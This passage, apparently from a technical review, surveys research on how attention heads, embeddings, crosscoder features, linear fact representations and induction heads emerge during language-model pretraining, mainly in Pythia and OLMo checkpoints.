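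In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, the average $R^2$ between the keys of two heads was below 0.05 before training, and the median was 0.57 after training. Predicting a head's keys from the five best other heads together gave an average $R^2$ of 0.76. The low starting value is about what chance would give, because each head's key matrix covers 128 of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. When the inputs are spread evenly, a random head therefore explains about $128/4{,}096$, or 3 per cent, of another's variation. The paper also proves that the best linear prediction between two random key matrices has a large error with very high probability.

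Checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model show the change over time. At first, a head's best predictor is almost always in another layer. Between steps 50,000 and 100,000, predictors in the same layer become more common, and they remain so. The weights change in a corresponding way. For a layer with $H$ heads, the overlap between their key matrices is

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{i=1}^{H}\text{rank}(W_{K,i}) - \text{rank}\big([W_{K,1},\dots,W_{K,H}]\big).$$

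If four heads use three dimensions each and together cover nine, the overlap is $12 - 9 = 3$. In OLMo 2, this overlap starts near zero and grows steadily for key matrices, more slowly for query matrices, and hardly at all for value matrices.

Heads in one layer therefore come to use similar features of the text to find matches, while the features they copy stay separate. They can still specialise, because heads with related keys can have different queries and outputs. The increase in $R^2$ alone would be weaker evidence. The theoretical result assumes inputs spread evenly in all directions, and if training instead concentrates the residual stream in a few directions, even unrelated heads become easier to predict from each other. The overlap measurement does not have this problem because it uses only the weights.

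### Which tokens models attend to

Different models also come to give the most attention to similar words in a text. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) average the attention each token receives over all heads and all later positions, giving one number per token. They rank the tokens by this number, remove the effect of position, and compare the rankings of different models. On 850 documents, the average correlation between one model and the consensus of 66 others was 0.87. It was near zero when the other models were given a different document.

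They also compared the 410-million-weight Pythia model's profile at 28 checkpoints with the average profile of four finished models from other families. The correlation rose from near zero at the start to 0.84 at the end, mostly before step 8,000. It began to rise only after Pythia's loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, the loss of a bigram model on the same text.

This order makes sense, because a model that predicts only from the current token gains nothing by attending to any particular earlier one. It also agrees with the small-weight theory, in which the output matrix learns bigrams while attention has barely changed. But Maiorca and colleagues call their evidence narrow. It comes from one model and one random seed, tested on 60 passages of at most 512 tokens, with no estimate of uncertainty. The threshold is also imprecise, because they fitted the bigram model on only 440 other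 passages. A bigram model fitted on more text would probably have a lower loss, which Pythia would reach later.

The agreement may be due more to the text than to attention. Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly each input token affects later predictions in Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention. For Mamba models, the resulting profile correlated with the attention consensus at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the same measurement on a Transformer.

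Models agree less in their individual heads. Maiorca and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to a model's total attention, weighted by the size of what it copies, and grouped the heads by depth. Within one model, this profile hardly changes from document to document, but between models with different architectures the correlation is only 0.37. Pretraining leads different models to use similar words in a text, but through heads arranged quite differently.

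## Observation: embeddings and internal representations in real pretraining runs

Attention heads read vectors from the residual stream and write vectors to it, so these vectors change as the heads change. The vectors are harder to follow through training than attention patterns. An attention weight of 0.8 on the previous token means the same thing at every checkpoint, but the fifth coordinate of an embedding may carry different information at step 1,000 than at step 100,000.

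### Comparing vectors when the axes move

Suppose training rotated every vector in a simple two-dimensional model by 90 degrees, and rotated the weight matrices that read those vectors to match. The predictions would stay the same, and the vectors for "frog" and "toad" would still point in almost the same direction. But each vector would be perpendicular to its earlier version, so comparing the two directly would make it look as if the model had lost everything it had learned.

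Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing distances between words. Suppose the distances at one checkpoint are 0.2 for frog–toad, 0.8 for toad–calculus and 0.9 for frog–calculus. If people rank the three pairs in the same order, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 1. If they swap the last two, two of the three comparisons agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The same calculation can compare a checkpoint with the finished model.

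The other common method is to train a probe, which is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property such as "plural noun" from a model's vectors. Researchers train a new probe at each checkpoint, so the method still works if the direction that encodes the property has changed. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

The first studies to probe language models over the course of training used masked models. In 2021, Leo Liu and colleagues probed checkpoints of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and found that it learned grammar quickly but facts and common sense more slowly. Angelica Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that BERT models abruptly develop attention heads that link grammatically related words, and that their grammatical ability improves afterwards. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and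 Bosselut object that tracking performance or overall changes in activations shows when a model changes but not how it represents a concept.

### What word embeddings learn, and when

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used similarity analysis to compare distances between input embeddings with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories. They analyzed 153 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 186 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

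In Pythia, the correlation with one set of human ratings nearly reached its final value within the first 10,000 steps, about 7 per cent of training. Correlations with parts of speech and verb classes peaked early and then settled slightly lower. OLMo gave similar results, except that its correlation with parts of speech kept rising.

The finished Pythia embeddings capture similarity, as between "car" and "truck", better than mere relatedness, as between "car" and "road". Their correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for similar pairs and 0.21 for related ones. For GloVe, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence counts, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50.

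A topic model would often put "car" and "road" in the same topic, but Pythia's input embeddings seem to reflect which words can replace each other more than which words share a subject, as the interchangeability map in the small-weight theory would suggest. The topic information could still be in the value matrices or later layers. Neither Papadimitriou and Prince nor the crosscoder studies below track the same-topic ratio across checkpoints, so the split between similarity and relatedness is the closest evidence here on how topics shape embeddings.

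Probes on the unembedding give an earlier date. He et al. trained them to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as animal nouns, from the unembedding rows of Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.87 over training. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and accuracy for 33 of them improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Probes given only a token's frequency, length and similar properties were less accurate than the unembedding probes from step 512 onwards.

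The different dates may be compatible, because a probe needs only one direction that separates animals from other words, whereas similarity analysis tests whether distances between many words follow the expected order. The two studies also used models of very different sizes. The choice of matrix probably matters less, because Papadimitriou and Prince got similar results for the unembedding.

### Frequency and crowding

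The embeddings of frequent words settle earlier in training. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances between embeddings in each group during training with those in the finished model. The top 100 words reached their final arrangement clearly before the next 100. Each occurrence changed a frequent word's embedding less than a rarer word's, so frequent words settle first because they occur so often.

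Only the 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting positions. In the other groups, distances at the end of training still correlated with distances at initialisation. The 1,000th most common word is still fairly common, so the thousands of rarer words in the vocabulary may keep more of this randomness. That would add noise to any measure that gives all words equal weight. Papadimitriou and Prince note that they cannot separate frequency from grammatical function, since words such as "the" and "of" are both frequent and grammatical.

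Embeddings keep changing after their correlations with meaning and grammar level off. Words of similar frequency rank move gradually closer throughout training. After step 20,000, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The largest decrease in distance was 0.476, and the largest increase was 0.176.

Frequency can also crowd the unembedding rows into a few directions. If the final vector at some position is $h$ and the model gives token $v$ probability $p_v$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes that token's row $w_v$ by

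$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[v \text{ is the next token}] - p_v)\,h.$$

Each update moves the correct token's row towards $h$ and every other row away from $h$. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all updates push its row away from whatever hidden states occur. The rows of other rare tokens receive similar pushes, and He and colleagues describe how the rows of many tokens therefore drift along shared directions.

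If word embeddings share a large component, unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to both raises their similarity to $9/10 = 0.9$, although the difference between them hasn't changed. The shared component also pushes the same-topic ratio of cosines towards 1. Subtracting the average row from every embedding removes the effect.

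Pythia and OLMo have separate input and unembedding matrices, so a token's input embedding gets a gradient from the loss only when the token occurs in the batch, and it doesn't receive this constant push. A model like BERT uses one matrix for both, so its input embeddings do receive it.

There is little direct evidence on how much crowding happens during training. He and colleagues centre the rows before analysing them, so their results exclude the growth of the average row. Papadimitriou and Prince compute distances from the ranks of each vector's coordinates, because earlier work found that a few oversized coordinates can distort other measures. Their results on meaning were nearly identical with cosine and ordinary distances, so oversized coordinates do not explain them, but this comparison does not measure crowding.

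### How a crosscoder dates a feature

Probes find only properties that a researcher thought to test. A crosscoder instead learns a single dictionary of features shared across several checkpoints, and each feature responds to some pattern in the text. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied a crosscoder to 32 Pythia checkpoints.

To fit the crosscoder, they run the same text through all the checkpoints and record the vector $a^{\theta}(x)$ that each checkpoint $\theta$ produces at token $x$ in a chosen layer. An encoder combines these vectors into one list of feature activations, most of which are zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which reconstructs its vector from the shared list:

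$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that increases with $f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert$, the size of feature $i$'s contribution at checkpoint $\theta$.

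The activation of a feature is shared, but its decoder vectors are not. If a feature helps to reconstruct the vectors at step 20,000 but not at step 500, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector at step 500 towards zero. The length of this vector, the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. Suppose one feature has these norms, scaled so that the largest is 1:

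| Step | Decoder norm | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.02 | Absent |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Below Ge and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | Present, so it appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | Strongest |
| 143,000 | 0.15 | Lost |

The scaling is necessary because doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors gives the same reconstruction. A norm can therefore show when a feature strengthened, but not whether it was stronger than another feature. The angle between a feature's decoder vectors at two checkpoints shows how far its direction turned.

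The method can fail by merging unrelated features or by splitting one feature into several. Ge and colleagues argue that merging would worsen the reconstruction, but they observed some splitting among very active features. They also compared decoder norms with the error of probes that predict whether a feature is active from each checkpoint's vectors. The average correlation was −0.87, so features with larger norms were generally easier to decode.

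### Most features in Pythia appear after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Their largest crosscoder for the smaller model has 98,304 features. Some features already exist in the randomly initialized network, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 and then usually persist.

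Most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000, and their new directions are almost perpendicular to their old ones. Later changes are gradual. The reorganisation of the unembedding that He and colleagues reported and the formation of induction heads happen in about the same period, although this does not show that any of these changes caused another.

Ge and colleagues interpret this as a shift from learning word statistics to learning features. Before the turning point, the model's predictions quickly approach the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs, and its loss approaches the lowest value these statistics allow.

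They also measured how the features share the available dimensions. With $w_i$ for the decoder vector of feature $i$ at one checkpoint and $\hat w_i$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, its dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Two perpendicular features each have a dimensionality of 1, while two identical features each have 1/2 because they share a dimension. The total dimensionality of all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 per cent of the layer's dimensions in the smaller model. This fits the idea that early features are compressed to make room for new ones, but the total also depends on the size of the crosscoder.

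More complex features tend to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features on a scale from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to the second A in A B … A B, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues consider this order consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But the induction heads in Xu's 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had formed by about step 3,000, well before most of these features appeared. Many of the features may be more specific uses of an ability the model already had,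 so we can't tell when heads formed from when features appeared in one layer.

Ge and colleagues tested whether features affect behaviour on three tasks, including subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, then removed the most important features or kept only those. Across training, removing a few dozen features was enough to destroy performance on each task, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. For agreement, features that detect plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that detect the end of phrases such as "near the desk". This is good causal evidence that the features affect behaviour at each checkpoint, but it does not explain why they appeared in that order.

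### Which layers settle first

There is little evidence on when different layers settle. Ge and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to each of the 12 layers of the 160-million-weight model. Most middle layers followed the pattern described above, but most features in the first two layers already existed at initialisation. Random embeddings give every token its own direction, so a feature that detects a particular token needs no training.

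Early in training, the unembedding lags behind the hidden states, and not only for subject–verb agreement. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, He et al. decoded hidden states from steps 256 and 512 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the unembedding from step 1,000. This lowered the loss by 1.50 at step 256 and by 0.15 at step 512.

These results don't establish a general order from early to late layers. In Im and colleagues' comparison with Pythia, the early layers departed first from the patterns predicted by word counts. A layer can therefore have stable features for single tokens while its weights keep changing in other ways.

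### Features that matter for grammar

Bayazit and colleagues used smaller groups of checkpoints, usually three at a time, and focused on features that affect subject–verb agreement. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or middle-layer activations changed noticeably. For the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Its accuracy on agreement tests rose from about 50 per cent at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion. They also studied OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion weights.

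For each feature, they estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if that feature's activation were set to zero. Their relative indirect effect, RelIE, is the share of this effect at each checkpoint:

$$\text{RelIE}_{i}^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

Here $\text{IE}_i^c$ is the estimated effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the shares are also 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

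| Feature in Pythia | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The examples suggest a shift from detecting particular pieces of words to detecting grammatical categories. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features themselves and acknowledge that this involves judgement. New features also kept appearing after accuracy levelled off.

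Many features that appear early in BLOOM's training respond to only one language. Later ones respond to the same grammatical pattern in several languages, such as relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The number of important features shared between languages was highest at the last checkpoint studied, especially for languages that use the Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

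RelIE discards the sign of each effect, so a feature that raises the correct verb's score by 0.4 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.4 at another gets shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. Such reversals are plausible, since Dahiya and Blondin found that information about a repeated name first hurt and later helped Pythia models. RelIE also relies on integrated gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues note that this approximation does not guarantee a causal effect.

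The Pythia checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, about step 500, already has features that affect agreement, whereas Ge and colleagues found that most features appear at step 1,000 or later. Both findings may be right, because the features at the earlier checkpoint mostly detect particular tokens.

### Facts become linear when they are frequent

Language models can represent some factual relations linearly. For example, a single matrix can turn a model's vector for "France" into an approximation of the vector from which it predicts "Paris", and the same matrix works for other countries and their capitals. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) examines when such linear relations form.

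For each relation, they look for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$o \approx \beta W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer, $o$ is the final vector that gives the answer, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. They estimate $W$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. They then use the fitted relation to edit a subject's vector, for example so that the model should say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score. This is a better test early in training than whether the linear map gives the same answer as the model, because a weak model may give one answer to everything.

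In one study, researchers examined 24 relations in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. They also counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with this count, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the frequency of the object alone.

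For the 7-billion-parameter model, average scores were above 0.9 when subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 4,000 for the smaller one and about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Three models are too few to show that larger models generally need fewer examples.

How often a relation's facts appear in the training data seems to matter more than the stage of training. Some frequent relations were already almost perfectly linear at 41 billion tokens, while some rare ones were still not linear at the end of training. However, the first checkpoint is too late to show when the frequent relations became linear. The result is also a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not change how often any fact appeared, and frequent relations such as a country's largest city may be simpler in other ways.

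A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44 per cent. These stars and constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. The linear relation can also come first. At one point in training, the causality score for the countries that foods come from was 65 per cent, while accuracy was only 42 per cent.

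Merullo and colleagues also used measures of linearity to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data. They trained a predictor on OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency for 65 per cent of objects, compared with 42 per cent when it used the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. For subject-object pairs, it was not clearly better than guessing the average.

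### Why a direction for truth might form

Many trained language models have a direction in their vectors that separates true statements from false ones, even across subjects. Next-token prediction doesn't directly require this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that the direction forms because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false near false. A model that recognises one false claim can then predict the next one more accurately.

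The evidence about ordinary text comes from news articles in which annotators labelled events as certain or not. Two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance predicts (0.09 against 0.04 per cent). This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the label applies to events that an article presents as not having happened, and an accurate article can report several of these.

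In their synthetic data, each sequence contains a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Recognising whether the first pair is correct saves at most

$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when predicting the last attribute. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

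The simplest model has one layer, uniform attention and a normalisation step that divides each vector by its length. Let $e_x$ be the embedding of subject $x$, $g(x)$ its correct attribute, and $u_y$ the output direction that raises the score of attribute $y$. The trained value matrix $W$ has approximately this effect:

$$We_x = -\alpha\, e_x + \beta\, u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta\, u_y.$$

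For "France, Paris", the two results cancel. For "France, Oslo", they leave the directions for France, Norway, Paris and Oslo. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the residual stream at the attribute contains the token's own embedding and a position vector, each of length 1, plus half the sum of the two results. Its squared length is 2 for the correct pair and $2 + 4\times\tfrac14 = 3$ for the wrong one.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. The position coordinate is 1 in both cases before normalisation, and afterwards it is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ for the correct pair and $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ for the wrong one. A linear classifier can then separate the two, which Ravfogel and colleagues prove is impossible in this model without normalisation. Normalisation also multiplies the shorter vector by a larger factor, which makes the model more confident about the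 next attribute after a correct statement.

A one-layer model with trainable embeddings and attention learned in two phases when 99 per cent of its training sequences were true. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small Transformers with MLPs went through the same two phases on English sentences about facts.

In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5 when a factual statement followed false sentences instead of true ones. Adding a "truth direction", a vector that points from the average false statement to the average true one, tended to raise this probability again. This direction therefore affects the model's answers, although the experiment does not show how it formed.

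Ravfogel and colleagues also followed the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. The probe in the table predicts whether the preceding context was true. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model is after false context than after true context.

| Step | Correct answer ranked first | Entropy gap | Probe score |
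|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap in Pythia, since the entropy gap and the probe score begin to rise while the model is still memorising most of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because Pythia keeps encountering new facts, whereas their small model sees all its facts from the start. The probe scored 0.38 on the untrained model, so differences of about 0.1 may be noise. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. Pythia therefore probably develops its truth direction through a different mechanism from the small model.

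## Training experiments on natural text: changing data, settings or attention

Researchers retrain models with one thing changed, such as the batch size, the text or the attention weights, to find out what makes attention heads and skills form. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments use small models and short runs.

### Batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They first kept the context at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, then kept the batch size at 16 sequences and varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens. In each run, they used the emergence point of the prefix-matching score to mark when induction heads formed.

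With larger batches or longer contexts, the heads emerged after fewer updates, probably because each update draws on more tokens. If $B$ is the batch size in sequences and $C$ the context length in tokens, the number of updates before the heads emerge is roughly

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the model has by then seen

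$$N = UBC = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, this gives $574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46$ million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048 give about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 updates. The emergence point marks the start of the rise, so this fits Xu's finding that the first strong induction head in Pythia 1B appeared between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Doubling the batch saves about 23 per cent of the updates but costs 55 per cent more tokens.

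Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 29 of their own models and six Pythia models. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, partly because the settings ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update, and even a rough rule would correlate well over that range. In a stricter test, they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest, which explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation.

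The table compares the formula with the average results of the six settings that they trained with three seeds each, in millions of tokens.

| Batch and context | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 × 256 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 46 | 53 |
| 16 × 2,048 | 60 | 94 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 170 | 127 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 407 | 426 |

The formula is usually accurate to within a third, but it is furthest off at the longest context. It predicts that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would save 35 per cent of the updates, but the actual saving was only 11 per cent. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 saved 16 per cent instead of the predicted 40. The effects of context length and batch size therefore both seem to weaken at large values.

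Aoyama and colleagues suspect that lengthening the context eventually delays the heads. In another series of runs, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads appeared later at the longest contexts than at medium ones. The researchers suggest, as a plausible explanation, that a longer context supplies more tokens per update and more repetitions but also has more positions for a head to search. Whatever the reason, the formula is a poor guide to contexts much longer than those they tested. Its constant $T$ also depends on the settings they held fixed, including the learning rate of their own models and probably the vocabulary size.

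A model that forms induction heads earlier is not necessarily better. With 1 billion training tokens and a context of 1,024, the final held-out loss fell as the batch size increased to 64 and rose at larger sizes. A run with very large batches forms its induction heads after few updates, but has few updates left to learn everything else.

### Text with fewer repetitions

Longer contexts contain more repeated phrases, so changing the context length also changes the amount of repetition. At context lengths of 16 tokens or fewer, which are too short for induction heads, more than 95 per cent of text chunks contain no repeated bigram. To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of training chunks with at least one repeated bigram from 30 to 100 per cent. They selected natural chunks because editing the text would have broken its grammar.

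With fewer repetitions, the prefix-matching score rose more slowly and ended lower. At 30 per cent, no induction head formed. The point in training at which the rise began did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that tokens per update determine when the heads start to form, and repetition determines how quickly they grow. The evidence that tokens per update determine the starting point is thin. The correlation between repetition and starting point was −0.64, which would be substantial if real, but seven runs are too few to tell. Chunks without repetitions probably also differ in other ways, for example by containing fewer names and lists.

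The Pythia models provide some indirect support. They were trained on the Pile, which is much more repetitive than the web text in Aoyama and colleagues' own runs, yet the same formula fits both sets of runs.

### How often a phrase repeats, and how reliably

A repeated token helps an induction head only if the token after it repeats too. Aoyama and colleagues therefore measure both frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

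To control both numbers, the researchers generated artificial text from the bigram frequencies of web text and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination. Heads formed only when both numbers were high enough, and the boundary is approximately

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

On this line, the fitted model predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. Reaching that score requires a reliability of about 0.37 if 10 per cent of tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only 1 per cent are.

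Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although repeated bigrams complete at 3 per cent of positions in both cases. A likely reason is that a head which copies after every repeated token makes the prediction worse whenever the copy is wrong, which happens nine times out of ten at a reliability of 0.1.

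However, the boundary does not hold for natural text. Models trained on natural text with 64-token contexts form induction heads, although 64-token chunks of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. According to the formula, induction heads would need a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, and models trained on artificial text with a reliability of 0.1 did not form them at any frequency.

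The averages probably hide the repetitions that matter. In the artificial text, repetition is equally reliable for every token. In real text, the same surname follows a first name almost every time, while the word after "the" keeps changing. A head can learn to limit copying to places where it improves prediction, as the induction heads in Bietti and colleagues' experiments did when the trigger characters were fixed. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform reliability is a sensible model of language.

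Finally, they replaced the web bigrams with transition tables of their own design. These varied in whether each token depends on the one before it, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and how unequal the token frequencies are. At high frequency and reliability (0.9 each), every table in which neighbouring tokens depend on each other produced induction heads. Near the boundary, the only table that did so combined this dependence with categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language.

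When the underlying table made each token independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when repetitions were very frequent and reliable. Some of these models still had high logit attribution and recall accuracy, so they had evidently learned to copy in some other way. The researchers have not identified this mechanism, and a search based on attention patterns alone would miss it.

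### Attention borrowed from a later checkpoint

Changing the data or the batch size alters every part of the network at once. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues instead changed only attention in existing Pythia checkpoints. They used ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Their four prompts tested copying a string, completing a word that occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in the sentence about Mary and John. The point in training when correct answers appear varies widely between seeds, but it is earlier on average in larger models.

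For each run, the researchers took the first checkpoint with the correct answer and the checkpoint just before it. They ran the prompt through the later one and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint and replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one. The head's contribution at position $i$ becomes

$$W_O^{\text{earlier}}\sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{later}}\,v_j^{\text{earlier}},$$

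so the head attends where it will attend later but copies what it copies now. They repeated this for every head, picked the 16 that most increased the probability of the correct answer, and replaced all 16 patterns together. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's gain. The 16 heads included previous-token and copying heads for the string task. In the Mary and John sentence, one head's attention at the last position moved from "John" to "Mary".

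The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to it. Other parts of the network changed between the two checkpoints, but most of those changes were unnecessary for the answer. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the last thing the earlier checkpoint needed, though it doesn't explain why they took so long to form.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads and measured their combined effect on the same prompt. The result may therefore be partly due to chance, a problem Dahiya and Blondin avoided by using separate prompts for the two steps. Baherwani and colleagues also discarded heads whose attention to the first token had increased at every position, because many attention sinks otherwise ranked among the top heads. Some of the discarded heads may have mattered for the answer.

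One check suggests that the selection is not mostly luck. For pairs of string-copying prompts in the 410-million-weight models, the two sets of 16 heads shared about 6 heads on average, compared with 1 or 2 expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 2 heads in one seed to 10 in another. Because the sets overlapped only partly, a model may use somewhat different heads for different prompts, even within a single kind of task.

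### A task where only the attention pattern is hard

Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern. Each example consists of 16 random bits followed by 16 computed bits. Each computed bit is the parity of three particular random bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to discover which three random bits determine each computed bit, and these stay the same throughout a training run.

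A one-layer Transformer with eight heads learned this in jumps, with the loss on each output bit staying flat and then falling suddenly. The order in which it learned the bits varied across seeds. In the jump the researchers examined most closely, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern for one output bit between steps 2,500 and 3,000.

Both the number of relevant bits and the length of the input affected the difficulty. With 16 input bits, patterns that involved about half of them were the hardest. With 32, the model learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. This makes sense because there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

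Parity is also unusually hard to learn. When the bits are random, knowing two of the three relevant ones gives no information about the answer, so attending to only two of them doesn't improve the prediction. Copying tasks are easier because even uniform attention over the context slightly favours the right token. The long plateaus on parity may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to learn attention patterns from ordinary text.

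In a second task, each new cell depends only on three neighbouring cells in the row before it. Although the pattern is simple, longer rows lengthened the initial plateau. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the correct cells, the plateau fell to about 100 steps at every row length. Aoyama and colleagues found that length had the opposite effect for most contexts. The difference probably arises because Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per update fixed and their task has no repeated phrases to become more common, so longer rows only made the correct cells harder to find.

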